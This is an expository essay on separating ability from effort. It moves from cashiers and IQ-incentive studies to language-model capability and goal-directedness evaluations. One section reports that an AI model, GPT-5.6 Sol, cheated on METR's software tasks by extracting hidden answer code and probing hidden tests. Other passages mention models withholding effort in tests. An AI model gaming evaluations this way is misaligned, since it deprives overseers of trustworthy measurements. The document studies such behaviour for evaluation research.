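An employer who estimates the three chances separately and multiplies them can underestimate how many forgeries a cashier catches, because she knows when her lamp is broken and rarely bothers to check notes then. Suppose the till records show that she checks 30 per cent of notes, the maintenance log shows that her lamp works half the time, and a test shows that she recognises 95 per cent of forgeries. Multiplying these gives 14 per cent. But suppose she checks 54 per cent of forged notes when the lamp works and 6 per cent when it doesn't, which averages 30 per cent. The lamp is then working for 90 per cent of her checks (0.27 ÷ 0.30), and if nothing else gets in her way she catches 26 per cent of forgeries, nearly twice the employer's estimate.

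Averaging over people who differ in ability can lead to the same mistake. Suppose half of the cashiers in a shop recognise 90 per cent of forgeries and check half of the notes. The other half recognise only 20 per cent and check one note in ten, because they do not expect checking to help. On average, the cashiers check 30 per cent of notes and recognise 55 per cent of forgeries, and multiplying these gives 16.5 per cent. But if the lamps work, they catch 23.5 per cent, because the cashiers who are better at recognising forgeries do most of the checking.

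Klehe and Latham's study provides evidence that ability and willingness go together in this way. The factor behind its measures of skill and knowledge correlated 0.44 with the factor behind its measures of motivation. They explain this with Albert Bandura's work on self-efficacy, people's belief that they can succeed at a particular task. Someone who doubts that an action will get her what she wants is less likely to choose it. The correlation alone does not establish this explanation, since motivated people may also have become more skilled by practising more. In either case, multiplying the averages would give too low an estimate.

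A test score can also overstate how well a cashier does at work. If she trusts her eye for easy forgeries and uses the lamp only for the most convincing ones, she will succeed less often when she checks than she did on the test. The safest way to estimate the chances is to observe the same agent on the same occasions, counting suitable conditions only among the occasions when she tried, and successes only among those when she tried in suitable conditions. A test that makes everyone try on every question includes attempts that people would not have made at work.

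### Effort in intelligence tests

The test score measures what the cashier can do only if she tries during the test, and test-takers may not try hard. If she had been bored and skipped a tenth of the notes, she would have scored about 86 per cent (0.9 × 0.95), and her employer would have underestimated her ability.

Angela Duckworth and colleagues examined this problem for intelligence tests in 2011. They combined the results of experiments, with about 2,000 participants in all, in which researchers had offered randomly chosen people a material reward for doing well. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points, and people with lower initial scores gained more. In a second study, observers watched videos of 251 adolescent boys taking an intelligence test and rated how motivated they seemed. The boys' scores predicted how they later did in education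 and work and whether they got into trouble with the law. These predictions were weaker after the researchers adjusted for the motivation ratings, especially for work and trouble with the law.

The combined estimate is less secure than it looks because it included work by Stephen Breuning, an American psychologist who had reported very large gains from rewards. In 1987 an official US investigation found that he had fabricated data in his research on drug treatments. That is a good reason to leave out his results on incentives, though it does not prove them false. In the video study, adjusting for a boy's apparent motivation also removes some of the effect of his ability, because a boy who finds the questions too hard may give up and look bored.

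Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported much smaller effects in 2022. In three experiments with 1,201 adults, no payment had a statistically significant effect on test scores, and larger payments did not help more than smaller ones. Together the experiments suggested a gain of about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points. In other studies with about 3,000 people, those who said they had tried harder scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.28. Bates and Gignac think this partly reflects ability, because people who expect to do well are more likely to report making an effort.

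Their results are better evidence about adult volunteers than Duckworth and colleagues' average, but they may not apply to people who do not want to take the test. A reward can do little to raise the score of someone who is already trying. A small average can also hide large individual effects. If one person in ten had hardly been trying and gained 25 points, while the others gained nothing, the average gain would be only 2.5 points. An employer or teacher who suspects that someone did not try should therefore test her again with a reward, even if the average effect is small.

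Uri Gneezy and colleagues found a clearer effect in schools in 2019. They gave pupils at two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai a mathematics test of 25 questions taken from an international survey of pupils. Just before the test, some of the American pupils received an envelope containing $25 and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they did not answer correctly. The Shanghai pupils could lose a similar amount in yuan. Since nobody knew about the money in advance, it could not have made them study harder, so any gain had to come from effort during the test.

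The American pupils attempted more questions and answered more of them correctly when money was at stake. The Shanghai pupils scored far higher than the American pupils without money at stake, and did not improve with it. Some of the original gap between the two groups was therefore due to effort. Money may have helped the American pupils more than the Nairobi students because a pupil can gain marks just by attempting questions she would otherwise have left blank.

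Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same improvement nationwide would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in mathematics in the 2012 survey. The estimate is only an illustration, because two schools cannot represent a country and pupils elsewhere might also do better if they were paid. To compare what pupils in different countries can do, researchers would have to offer rewards in all of them.

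## When a language model counts as trying

Gneezy and colleagues could pay pupils to try harder in a test, but nobody can check a language model's effort by offering it money. A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, so it is not obvious what trying would mean for it. The schema does not apply until someone defines this. A model might give a wrong output because it lacks a capacity, or only because it was doing something other than the task.

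The philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis of ability to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They define trying by what best explains the model's output, without assuming that language models are agents. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses their definition.

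### Right answers by coincidence

A simpler view is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds at it under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people who work on machine learning think of abilities this way. This view already allows for masks, since a model that fails with one prompt (the text someone gives it) may succeed with another. It also excludes flukes, such as a correct proof from a program that picks words at random.

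However, reliable success can be a coincidence. In one of their examples, Kevin separates Ming dynasty vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen these vases before and memorised which were forgeries. Or he may just be picking out the worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries in this collection. He would then do badly with a new collection.

Language models have succeeded in similar ways. In 2019 Tom McCoy and his colleagues examined BERT, a language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It seemed to rely largely on rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. "The porter thanked the pianist" has the same words as "The pianist thanked the porter" but does not follow from it. BERT did much worse on examples where these rules give the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely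 memorised a well-known set of questions about causes and effects.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which the following reliably holds across examples of the task:

*If the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the model succeeds.*

Being "directed at the task" plays the role of trying in the schema. The account does not depend on whether a model directed at the task is really trying.

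Using a rule of thumb can still count as having an ability if the rule works on every relevant example. If worn vases were always forgeries, Harding and Sharadin would say that Kevin can detect forgeries by looking for wear. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which takes up their discussion, argues that BERT's failures matter more when we ask whether it understands language in general than when we ask a narrower question.

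### Changing the numbers and changing the words

Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether an output is directed at a task by altering the input. The output should change if the alteration is relevant to the task and stay the same if it is not. Suppose someone asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and it outputs 57. If it is adding, its output should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

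Now suppose the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57". The model again gives the right answer, 57, but it still outputs 57 when we change the 23 in the sum to 24. Following the instruction explains its output better than adding does. If the prompt instead asks for a random number from 50 to 60, the model will give the right answer about one time in eleven, but its output will also vary when only the wording changes.

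The table adds two further cases.

| What the model is doing | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | The sum of 23 and 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding correctly | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Outputting 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Adding, but always ending up one too high | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| Multiplying | 782 | 816 | 782 |

The model whose answers are always one too high passes the test, although every answer is wrong. It should pass, because trying and failing is the best evidence that a capacity is missing. But the model that multiplies also passes, and it is not trying to add, so the two conditions are not enough. We also have to compare addition with other explanations of the output, such as multiplication, which predicts 782 exactly.

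The first condition also needs care, because the tester has to choose changes that alter the right answer. If 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 33, both numbers change but a model that adds correctly still outputs 57. Changes that alter the answer are harder to find for yes-or-no questions, where most changes may leave it the same. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way of applying their definition and accept that it does not suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input is relevant.

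### What belongs to the model

The definition mentions background conditions, so we need to distinguish the model from its circumstances. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every token that could come next. A tokenizer first divides the text into tokens, and a sampling procedure uses the scores to pick the next one. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling procedure and the prompt as background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin examines the vases, so a confusing prompt is a situational defeater.

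They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. Under their rule, whatever researchers hold fixed in every evaluation may count as part of the model. If everyone tested a model together with the same calculator, it would make sense to ask what the two can do as one system.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step many times before it answers. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the model first got it wrong because its computation was limited, not because it was unable to solve the problem. By Harding and Sharadin's rule, the number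 of repetitions is a background condition as long as researchers vary it. If a company always ran the model with four repetitions, the same limit could count as part of the model. As with the exhausted pianist, whether the limit belongs to the model or to its circumstances depends on what the person asking is prepared to vary.

A prompt can also hide an ability by requiring a second one. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, such as "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The models often did better when tested by probability. A model can evidently favour grammatical sentences without being able to answer questions about them.

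For this reason, giving two models the same prompt does not make a comparison fair. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best. Bitterman dealt with the same difficulty in comparing species. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which researchers concluded that people handle sentences with nested clauses better than language models do, although only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

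If we choose the best prompt for each model, we might choose one that contains the answers. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that merely repeats those answers is not trying to do the task. A prompt that explains a method step by step is harder to classify. The output then changes with the numbers in the problem, as it should, but the prompt may have supplied much of the skill, as the extra pictures probably did for Wright's pigeons. Harding and Sharadin's account implies that the model had the ability all along, because a prompt doesn't change the core function. That may be acceptable if we add that the model can do the task *when given the method*.

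Some conditions prevent success however good the prompt is. Companies often run a separate content filter that blocks harmful outputs before users see them. Suppose a filter blocks all hate speech. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its general ability to produce hate speech but lacks the ability to do so when deployed with the filter. The filter masks the general ability, as a locked piano masks a pianist's ability to play. The system made up of the model and the filter does lack the ability. Which description matters depends on whether someone might remove the filter, for instance after stealing the model.

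### Discarding what is not an attempt

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a protocol for evaluating models:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many examples of it.
2. Run the model on these examples under several sets of background conditions.
3. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs are attempts at the task, and discard the rest.
4. Conclude that the model can do the task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds in the outputs that remain.

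Suppose a model answers 100 addition problems. It adds in 60 of them and gets 57 right. In the other 40 it does something else and gets 4 right by chance. An ordinary score would be 61 per cent, but the protocol gives 95 per cent (57 ÷ 60).

The result becomes less reliable as the evaluator discards more outputs. If only three attempts remain and all succeed, the model may still be poor at the task, because a model that succeeds half the time would get all three right one time in eight. Harding and Sharadin also warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries only on a narrow range of examples.

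*Position* (2025) argues that evaluators need an explicit theory of capability to interpret test results, and describes several. One breaks a capability down into separate skills. The sum 3 + 4 − 1, for instance, requires both addition and subtraction. A model with every skill a question requires answers correctly unless it slips, and in one version a model that lacks even one of them can succeed only by guessing. A right answer can therefore come from skill or a guess, and a wrong answer from a slip or a missing skill. But the theory has no separate category for a model that was not attempting the question. A model that had found the answer key would have to be classed as either skilled or an extraordinarily lucky guesser.

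### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden answers

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

Sol often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its intermediate submissions also contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of software.

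The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored these runs.

| Scoring of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In full-time work, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks, and 11,400 hours, the upper limit of the middle estimate, is more than five years.

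Harding and Sharadin's test suggests that copying a hidden answer is not an attempt at the intended task. If someone changed the task but left the old answer in the hidden file, a model that was copying would still submit the old answer, just as a model told to output 57 would still output 57 if the numbers changed. Counting such a run as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. The model may still have that skill, though, even if the run is counted as a failure.

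The runs in which Sol looked for the hidden tests are harder to classify. A model that has seen the tests may still have to write a program that passes them, much as a student who has seen the exam questions may still have to work out the answers. Such a run could include a real attempt at part of the task. Whether it counts as an attempt at the whole task depends on how much the evaluator meant the model to do without help.

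If copying is not an attempt, the protocol discards those runs, which would seem to favour the estimate of 71 hours. But discarding them is safe only if Sol would have done about as well in them as in other runs of similar length, and it might have cheated mainly when it was stuck. Suppose it honestly attempts 10 of 20 long tasks, solving 5, and cheats on the other 10. Discarding the runs in which it cheated gives a success rate of 50 per cent. Its true rate is 25 per cent if it would have failed all the tasks it cheated on, and 75 per cent if it would have solved them all. We met the same problem with the cashier who mostly checks banknotes when her lamp is working.

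The lowest and highest estimates, 11.3 and 270 hours, can therefore serve as rough limits, since they correspond to honest attempts always failing or always succeeding in the runs where Sol cheated. This range is too wide to be of much use, and it doesn't account for statistical error or any cheating that METR missed. Discarding those runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when so few attempts remain.

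METR instead relied on Sol's scores on other tests, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. Another option is to change the background conditions, as the protocol recommends. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so different instructions might produce more honest attempts at the long tasks.

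### Aims that behaviour leaves open

The perturbation test can distinguish adding from repeating a number, but sometimes two explanations predict the same outputs in every test anyone has tried. For example, a model might be solving a type of problem, or it might have memorised so many similar problems that no rewording reveals the difference. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour never completely settles what an output is directed at, and suggest that researchers may also have to look at the computation inside the model.

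Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which this helped. Neel Nanda and his colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. They found that the network already contained a general method for solving these problems when memorised answers were still spoiling its performance on new ones. Testing only its answers would have made it seem less capable than it was.

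But Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that such methods are too fragile to settle whether language models have anything like beliefs, desires or intentions, and that this research has to be grounded in behaviour. Nanda's case fits their argument, because the network later solved new problems correctly, which supported the researchers' interpretation of what they had found inside it. A method of addition is also much easier to recognise than an intention to cheat.

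### How often a model will try

Even if we reliably know that a model can do something, we may not know how often it will try. After a language model's main training, companies often train it further on people's preferences between outputs. Harding and Sharadin think that this usually leaves harmful abilities in place but makes the model much less likely to use them. Their evidence is that a little more training reverses the effect and that suitable prompts can get around it. In the rule for prediction, such training lowers the chance that the model tries. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt can raise that chance, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. A model may also withhold effort in a test, as *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses.

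If the additional training worked perfectly, the model would never try to produce hate speech, and Lehrer's objection to the conditional analysis would apply to it. Harding and Sharadin could then require that some action the model is reasonably likely to take would lead to success. But this would make the model's ability depend partly on how likely it is to try, and their account otherwise keeps the two separate.

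Two groups of researchers have since tried to directly measure that likelihood, which they call a propensity (a tendency to behave in a certain way). *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. Capabilities show in how a model's success varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and propensities in how its behaviour varies with incentives, such as whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified or suggests that someone is watching. To measure either, researchers should decide which features of the situation matter, vary them and record how the probability of the behaviour changes, which a single average score does not show.

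This approach can also help with abilities that are too dangerous to test directly. Engineers estimate a beam's strength without breaking it, and researchers could similarly test a model on harmless tasks that share features with a dangerous one. Voudouris and colleagues admit that finding the right features is the main difficulty.

Demands and incentives may be hard to vary separately. If a model cheats more on harder tasks, increasing the difficulty changes both what it tries to do and how well it would do the task if it tried. Voudouris and colleagues also accept that there may be other kinds of feature, such as the time available for deliberation, which might define a further kind of disposition. A time limit would then fall under neither capability nor propensity.

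Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a formula. More of a capability never makes success less likely, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A model that is too cautious takes the first, and one that is too reckless takes the third, even if both can do the arithmetic. The formula is

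*chance of success = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).*

Here *θ* is the model's level of caution, and *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest levels that suit the question. The function *σ* rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at 0. *a* sets how sharply success falls off near the limits, and *A* makes the highest possible chance of success equal to 1. For this question the limits are −3 and 1. With a basic steepness of 1, which the formula adjusts for the width of the range, a model at −1 is certain to succeed. A model at 1 succeeds about 54 per cent of the time, and one at 2 about 17 per cent.

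They tested the formula on six families of language models, using prompts to make the models more or less cautious, sociable, willing to answer when unsure, or biased towards red over blue. They used easy questions so that wrong answers would mostly reflect these tendencies and not a lack of ability. The propensities they estimated from one set of questions predicted the models' behaviour on others. Propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more propensities, on the grounds that comparing a model's capabilities with a task's demands is not enough to predict what it will do.

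However, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to produce the tendencies they measured. A tendency that nobody asked for, such as Sol's cheating, is harder to measure, especially if it changes with the wording of the task.

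## Language models that measure blocks too few times

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (April 2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tried to measure how far models fail to make full use of their abilities when no prompt has asked them to hold back. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compared what models did with what the models could have done, much as Sackett compared cashiers' everyday speed with their top speed. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that measures a block once and then guesses is still trying, but Everitt and colleagues wanted to know how much of its ability such an attempt uses.

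### Building towers

The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, using written commands such as "measure a" and "stack a on b". They could write out their reasoning before each command. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The instructions said that measurements might be inaccurate, that repeating them would help, and that the models could take as many as they liked.

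Suppose two blocks are 10 cm and 9 cm high. If a model measures each of them once, the shorter block will look taller about 23 per cent of the time. If it measures each of them four times and averages the results, this falls to about 7 per cent, and with sixteen measurements of each it is well below 1 per cent.

There were four main tasks. For each one, Everitt and colleagues also tested the model separately on the subtasks it involved.

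| Task | What the model had to do | Subtasks tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and then build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
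| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each command had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The tasks were still modest, because five blocks can form only 15 different pairs of towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested three Google Gemini models, three OpenAI GPT models and two Anthropic Claude models. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks. The researchers left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. The larger models seldom failed to finish, but leaving out these runs may have made the smaller ones look better than they should, because a model that never finishes is not making good use of its abilities.

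### The formula

The score compares a model's result, or "return", with two others:

*goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (return with full use of capabilities − random return).*

In Information Gathering, the return is the height of the tower. The random return is the average height of a tower made from two blocks chosen at random. To estimate the return with full use of capabilities, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, they took a set of blocks and added to every height an error the model had made in the height-estimation subtask. They then picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded their true heights.

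Suppose five blocks are 9.8, 9.0, 7.0, 6.2 and 5.5 cm high. The tallest possible tower is 18.8 cm, and two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. A certain model estimates heights well but not perfectly, so its simulated towers average 18.5 cm. Its actual towers average only 17 cm. Its score is

*(17 − 15) ÷ (18.5 − 15) = 2 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.57.*

The model achieved 57 per cent of the improvement over chance that its measuring ability made possible. Its towers were 1.5 cm shorter than one would have predicted from the subtask alone.

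A second model might estimate heights so badly that its simulated towers average 17 cm. If its actual towers also average 17 cm, it scores 1, although it builds no better than the first. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and a score above 1 means the model's subtask results understated what it could do.

### One measurement of each block

Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but went ahead without them and did not build the best towers.

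A model can sometimes take fewer measurements and still do the task well. In another run, the same model had to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks. It measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two once each, an average of 2.5 per block, and built the tallest possible tower. The goal-directedness score allows for this because it depends on the tower, not the number of measurements.

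Most models still fell short of full use by this score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their slight apparent shortfall in the two tasks that required measuring could have been due to chance. The models also had weaknesses besides measuring. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models in Plan and Execute.

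The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues compared this order with the results of two other tests. In the first, a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The order was similar except for the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight. In the second, the researchers counted how many measurements each model took in the height-estimation subtask, and the order was similar except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A model's score on one task is therefore some guide to how much of its ability it will use on another, at least with blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in many settings before treating goal-directedness as an established trait.

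The online commentary *GDM paper* presents the same results more favourably, with the two best models above 95 per cent and even GPT-4 above 70. It concludes that the measure is mostly "saturated", meaning that the best models already score too high for it to show whether later ones are more goal-directed. It adds that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks from which the overall result can be calculated.

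### Longer text and missing guidance

A larger task also gives a model more text to process. Models often do worse as their context, the text available to them at a given moment, gets longer. This resource limit could explain the drop in performance without any lack of effort.

To test whether long contexts explain the models' lack of goal-directedness, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time without clearing the earlier text. They asked for the height of block a, then block b, and so on, and finally asked the model to build the tower or towers. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, even though the context was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in the Combined task, where it did worse with long contexts when there were four or more blocks. They concluded that long contexts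 are not the full explanation.

This is good evidence that context length is not the main cause, at least for the Gemini models, but weaker evidence that low effort is. Asking for each height separately also indicates that each one deserves a careful estimate, which would help a model that was willing to measure but did not see how accurate it needed to be.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models can see how the subtasks fit together. They read the models' outputs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring before stacking. But in the three tasks with two towers, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. A model can also know that it should measure without knowing when to stop. *CaRT* (2025) treats knowing when to stop as a skill and trains models to recognise when they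 have enough information. A model without this skill would lack part of the capacity for the task, however hard it tried. That does not explain the run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it needed more measurements and took none, but it may explain others.

### Low effort in the subtasks

The method also assumes that the subtasks reveal everything a model can do. In one height-estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, averaged the results and answered 9.26 cm. The true height was 9.46 cm. The model could have taken more measurements without penalty, and they would probably have brought its answer closer, so its error reflects both when it stopped measuring and how well it could estimate.

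Everitt and colleagues use the number of measurements in this same subtask as a sign of goal-directedness, so they cannot also treat the subtask as a pure test of ability. They assume only that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. If models use less than their full ability in both, the formula makes them look more goal-directed than they are. If the first model in the example had taken so few measurements in the subtask that its simulated towers averaged 17.2 cm, its score would have been 0.91 (2 ÷ 2.2). If it had measured enough to find the two tallest blocks every time, its simulated towers would have averaged 18.8 cm and its score would have been 0.53 (2 ÷ 3.8). A score above 0.95 therefore does not prove that a model uses nearly all of its ability.

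### Other aims from training

A model may stop measuring early because it is pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. They compare such background goals to an animal's need to save energy, and measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt.

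*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in writing. When a prompt asked for several things, models often left out whole parts of the answer. One hypothesis in the paper is that training on people's preferences has taught models to be concise. But in some cases the models wrote little more even when asked for detail, and one answer grew only from 269 to 299 words.

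If a preference for brevity is the cause, the model still does less than it can towards the stated goal, so this is a motivational defeater. But the remedy would be different, because encouragement might do little, while an instruction to measure every block ten times would override the preference. If the model followed that instruction and built taller towers, this would show that it could already measure the blocks well enough.

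In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) accept that Everitt and colleagues' method may help to separate goal-directedness from ability, but deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that behaviour often fits several goals that differ only in detail, such as winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain time. A model that measures each block once scores badly if its goal is the tallest tower, but might score perfectly if its goal is a fairly tall tower in a few steps. Everitt and colleagues' score is still useful to someone who asks for the tallest tower and wants to know how far the model will pursue that goal. But we cannot tell from a low score whether the model was pursuing another goal or not pursuing any goal very hard.

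### Whether "motivation" is more than a label

Everitt and colleagues also describe their results in terms of motivation, and ask whether models "sometimes slack off". If "motivation" is only a name for the gap between what a model does and what it can do, it cannot explain the gap. Hull avoided this problem by tying his incentive term to the reward an animal had been finding. We would similarly want a language model's motivation to depend on something other than the task and to predict its behaviour in other settings.

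Everitt and colleagues tested how prompts affected Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Information Gathering task. They told it in one prompt to "really go for it" and in another that its answer did not matter, so why bother. The first prompt improved the towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than it could have if it had fully used its capabilities. Either the encouragement was too weak or most of the gap had another cause.

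In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that motivation is a useful concept for models. They asked five models to rate how motivated they were, from 0 to 100, to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were fairly stable, and when a model later had to choose between two tasks, it tended to choose the one it had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the models' work, as judged by another language model, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. Nahum and colleagues do not claim that motivation exists as a state inside the models.

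The correlation between motivation ratings and quality may reflect ability as well as willingness. The models gave low ratings to tasks they could not finish, such as counting to a billion. When asked to break their ratings down, they also tended to report more motivation for tasks they had mastered. The ratings may also partly reflect what people write about motivation, since models reported being highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, which no language model can do.

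The experiments with prompts are better evidence, because the researchers changed the prompt while keeping the task the same. Describing a task as futile or meaningless reduced the models' effort and the quality of their work. Encouragement, threats and promises of money raised their ratings, but had mixed effects on what they did. One explanation is that the models were already trying about as hard as they could, so only discouragement could change their effort much. Payment may have done little for the adults in Bates and Gignac's intelligence tests for the same reason. But the prompt about futility also said there was no point in trying hard, so a model that wrote less may just have been following instructions.

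"Motivation" is therefore slightly more than a label, since it groups prompt effects, choices between tasks and a fairly stable ranking of models. It does not yet explain why a model stops measuring.

### A map inside the model

To find the cause, researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model had to find its way to a goal on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares with varying numbers of walls. The prompt showed the whole grid, so the model did not have to explore or measure anything.

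The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. We cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it was failing to pursue the goal or had lost track of where things were. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small networks, called probes, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. They call the result a cognitive map, the term Tolman used for what he thought rats learned in a maze. The better kind of probe identified around 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions.

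On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This inference needs some caution. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many wrong moves look right. The figure was 88 per cent on fairly open grids but only 37 per cent in mazes. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, which Arghal and colleagues attribute to the probes locating things imprecisely. They tried to change the model's moves by altering its activations, but this worked only when they changed every layer at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the particular information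 that the probes read.

In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues left a useless key on the grid. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is another case of training interfering with the goal in the prompt.

A similar study of the block tasks could examine a model's activations for signs of how certain it is about each height. If the model still seemed uncertain about a height when it stopped measuring, low effort or a competing aim would be the more likely explanation. If it seemed certain, it had probably misjudged its evidence.

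### Newer models

Newer models have superseded all eight that Everitt and colleagues tested. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but these often invented the results of their own commands. The scores are therefore little evidence of how later reasoning models would perform.

Other studies have tested whether newer models gather enough information, without using Everitt and colleagues' measure. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models differed widely in how much they scanned their surroundings and took measurements in a game. GPT-5 mini did much of this early on, whereas Qwen3 did very little and used most of its energy on other actions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people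 with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People gradually explored the task, while most of the models kept using the first solution they found or did surprisingly badly.

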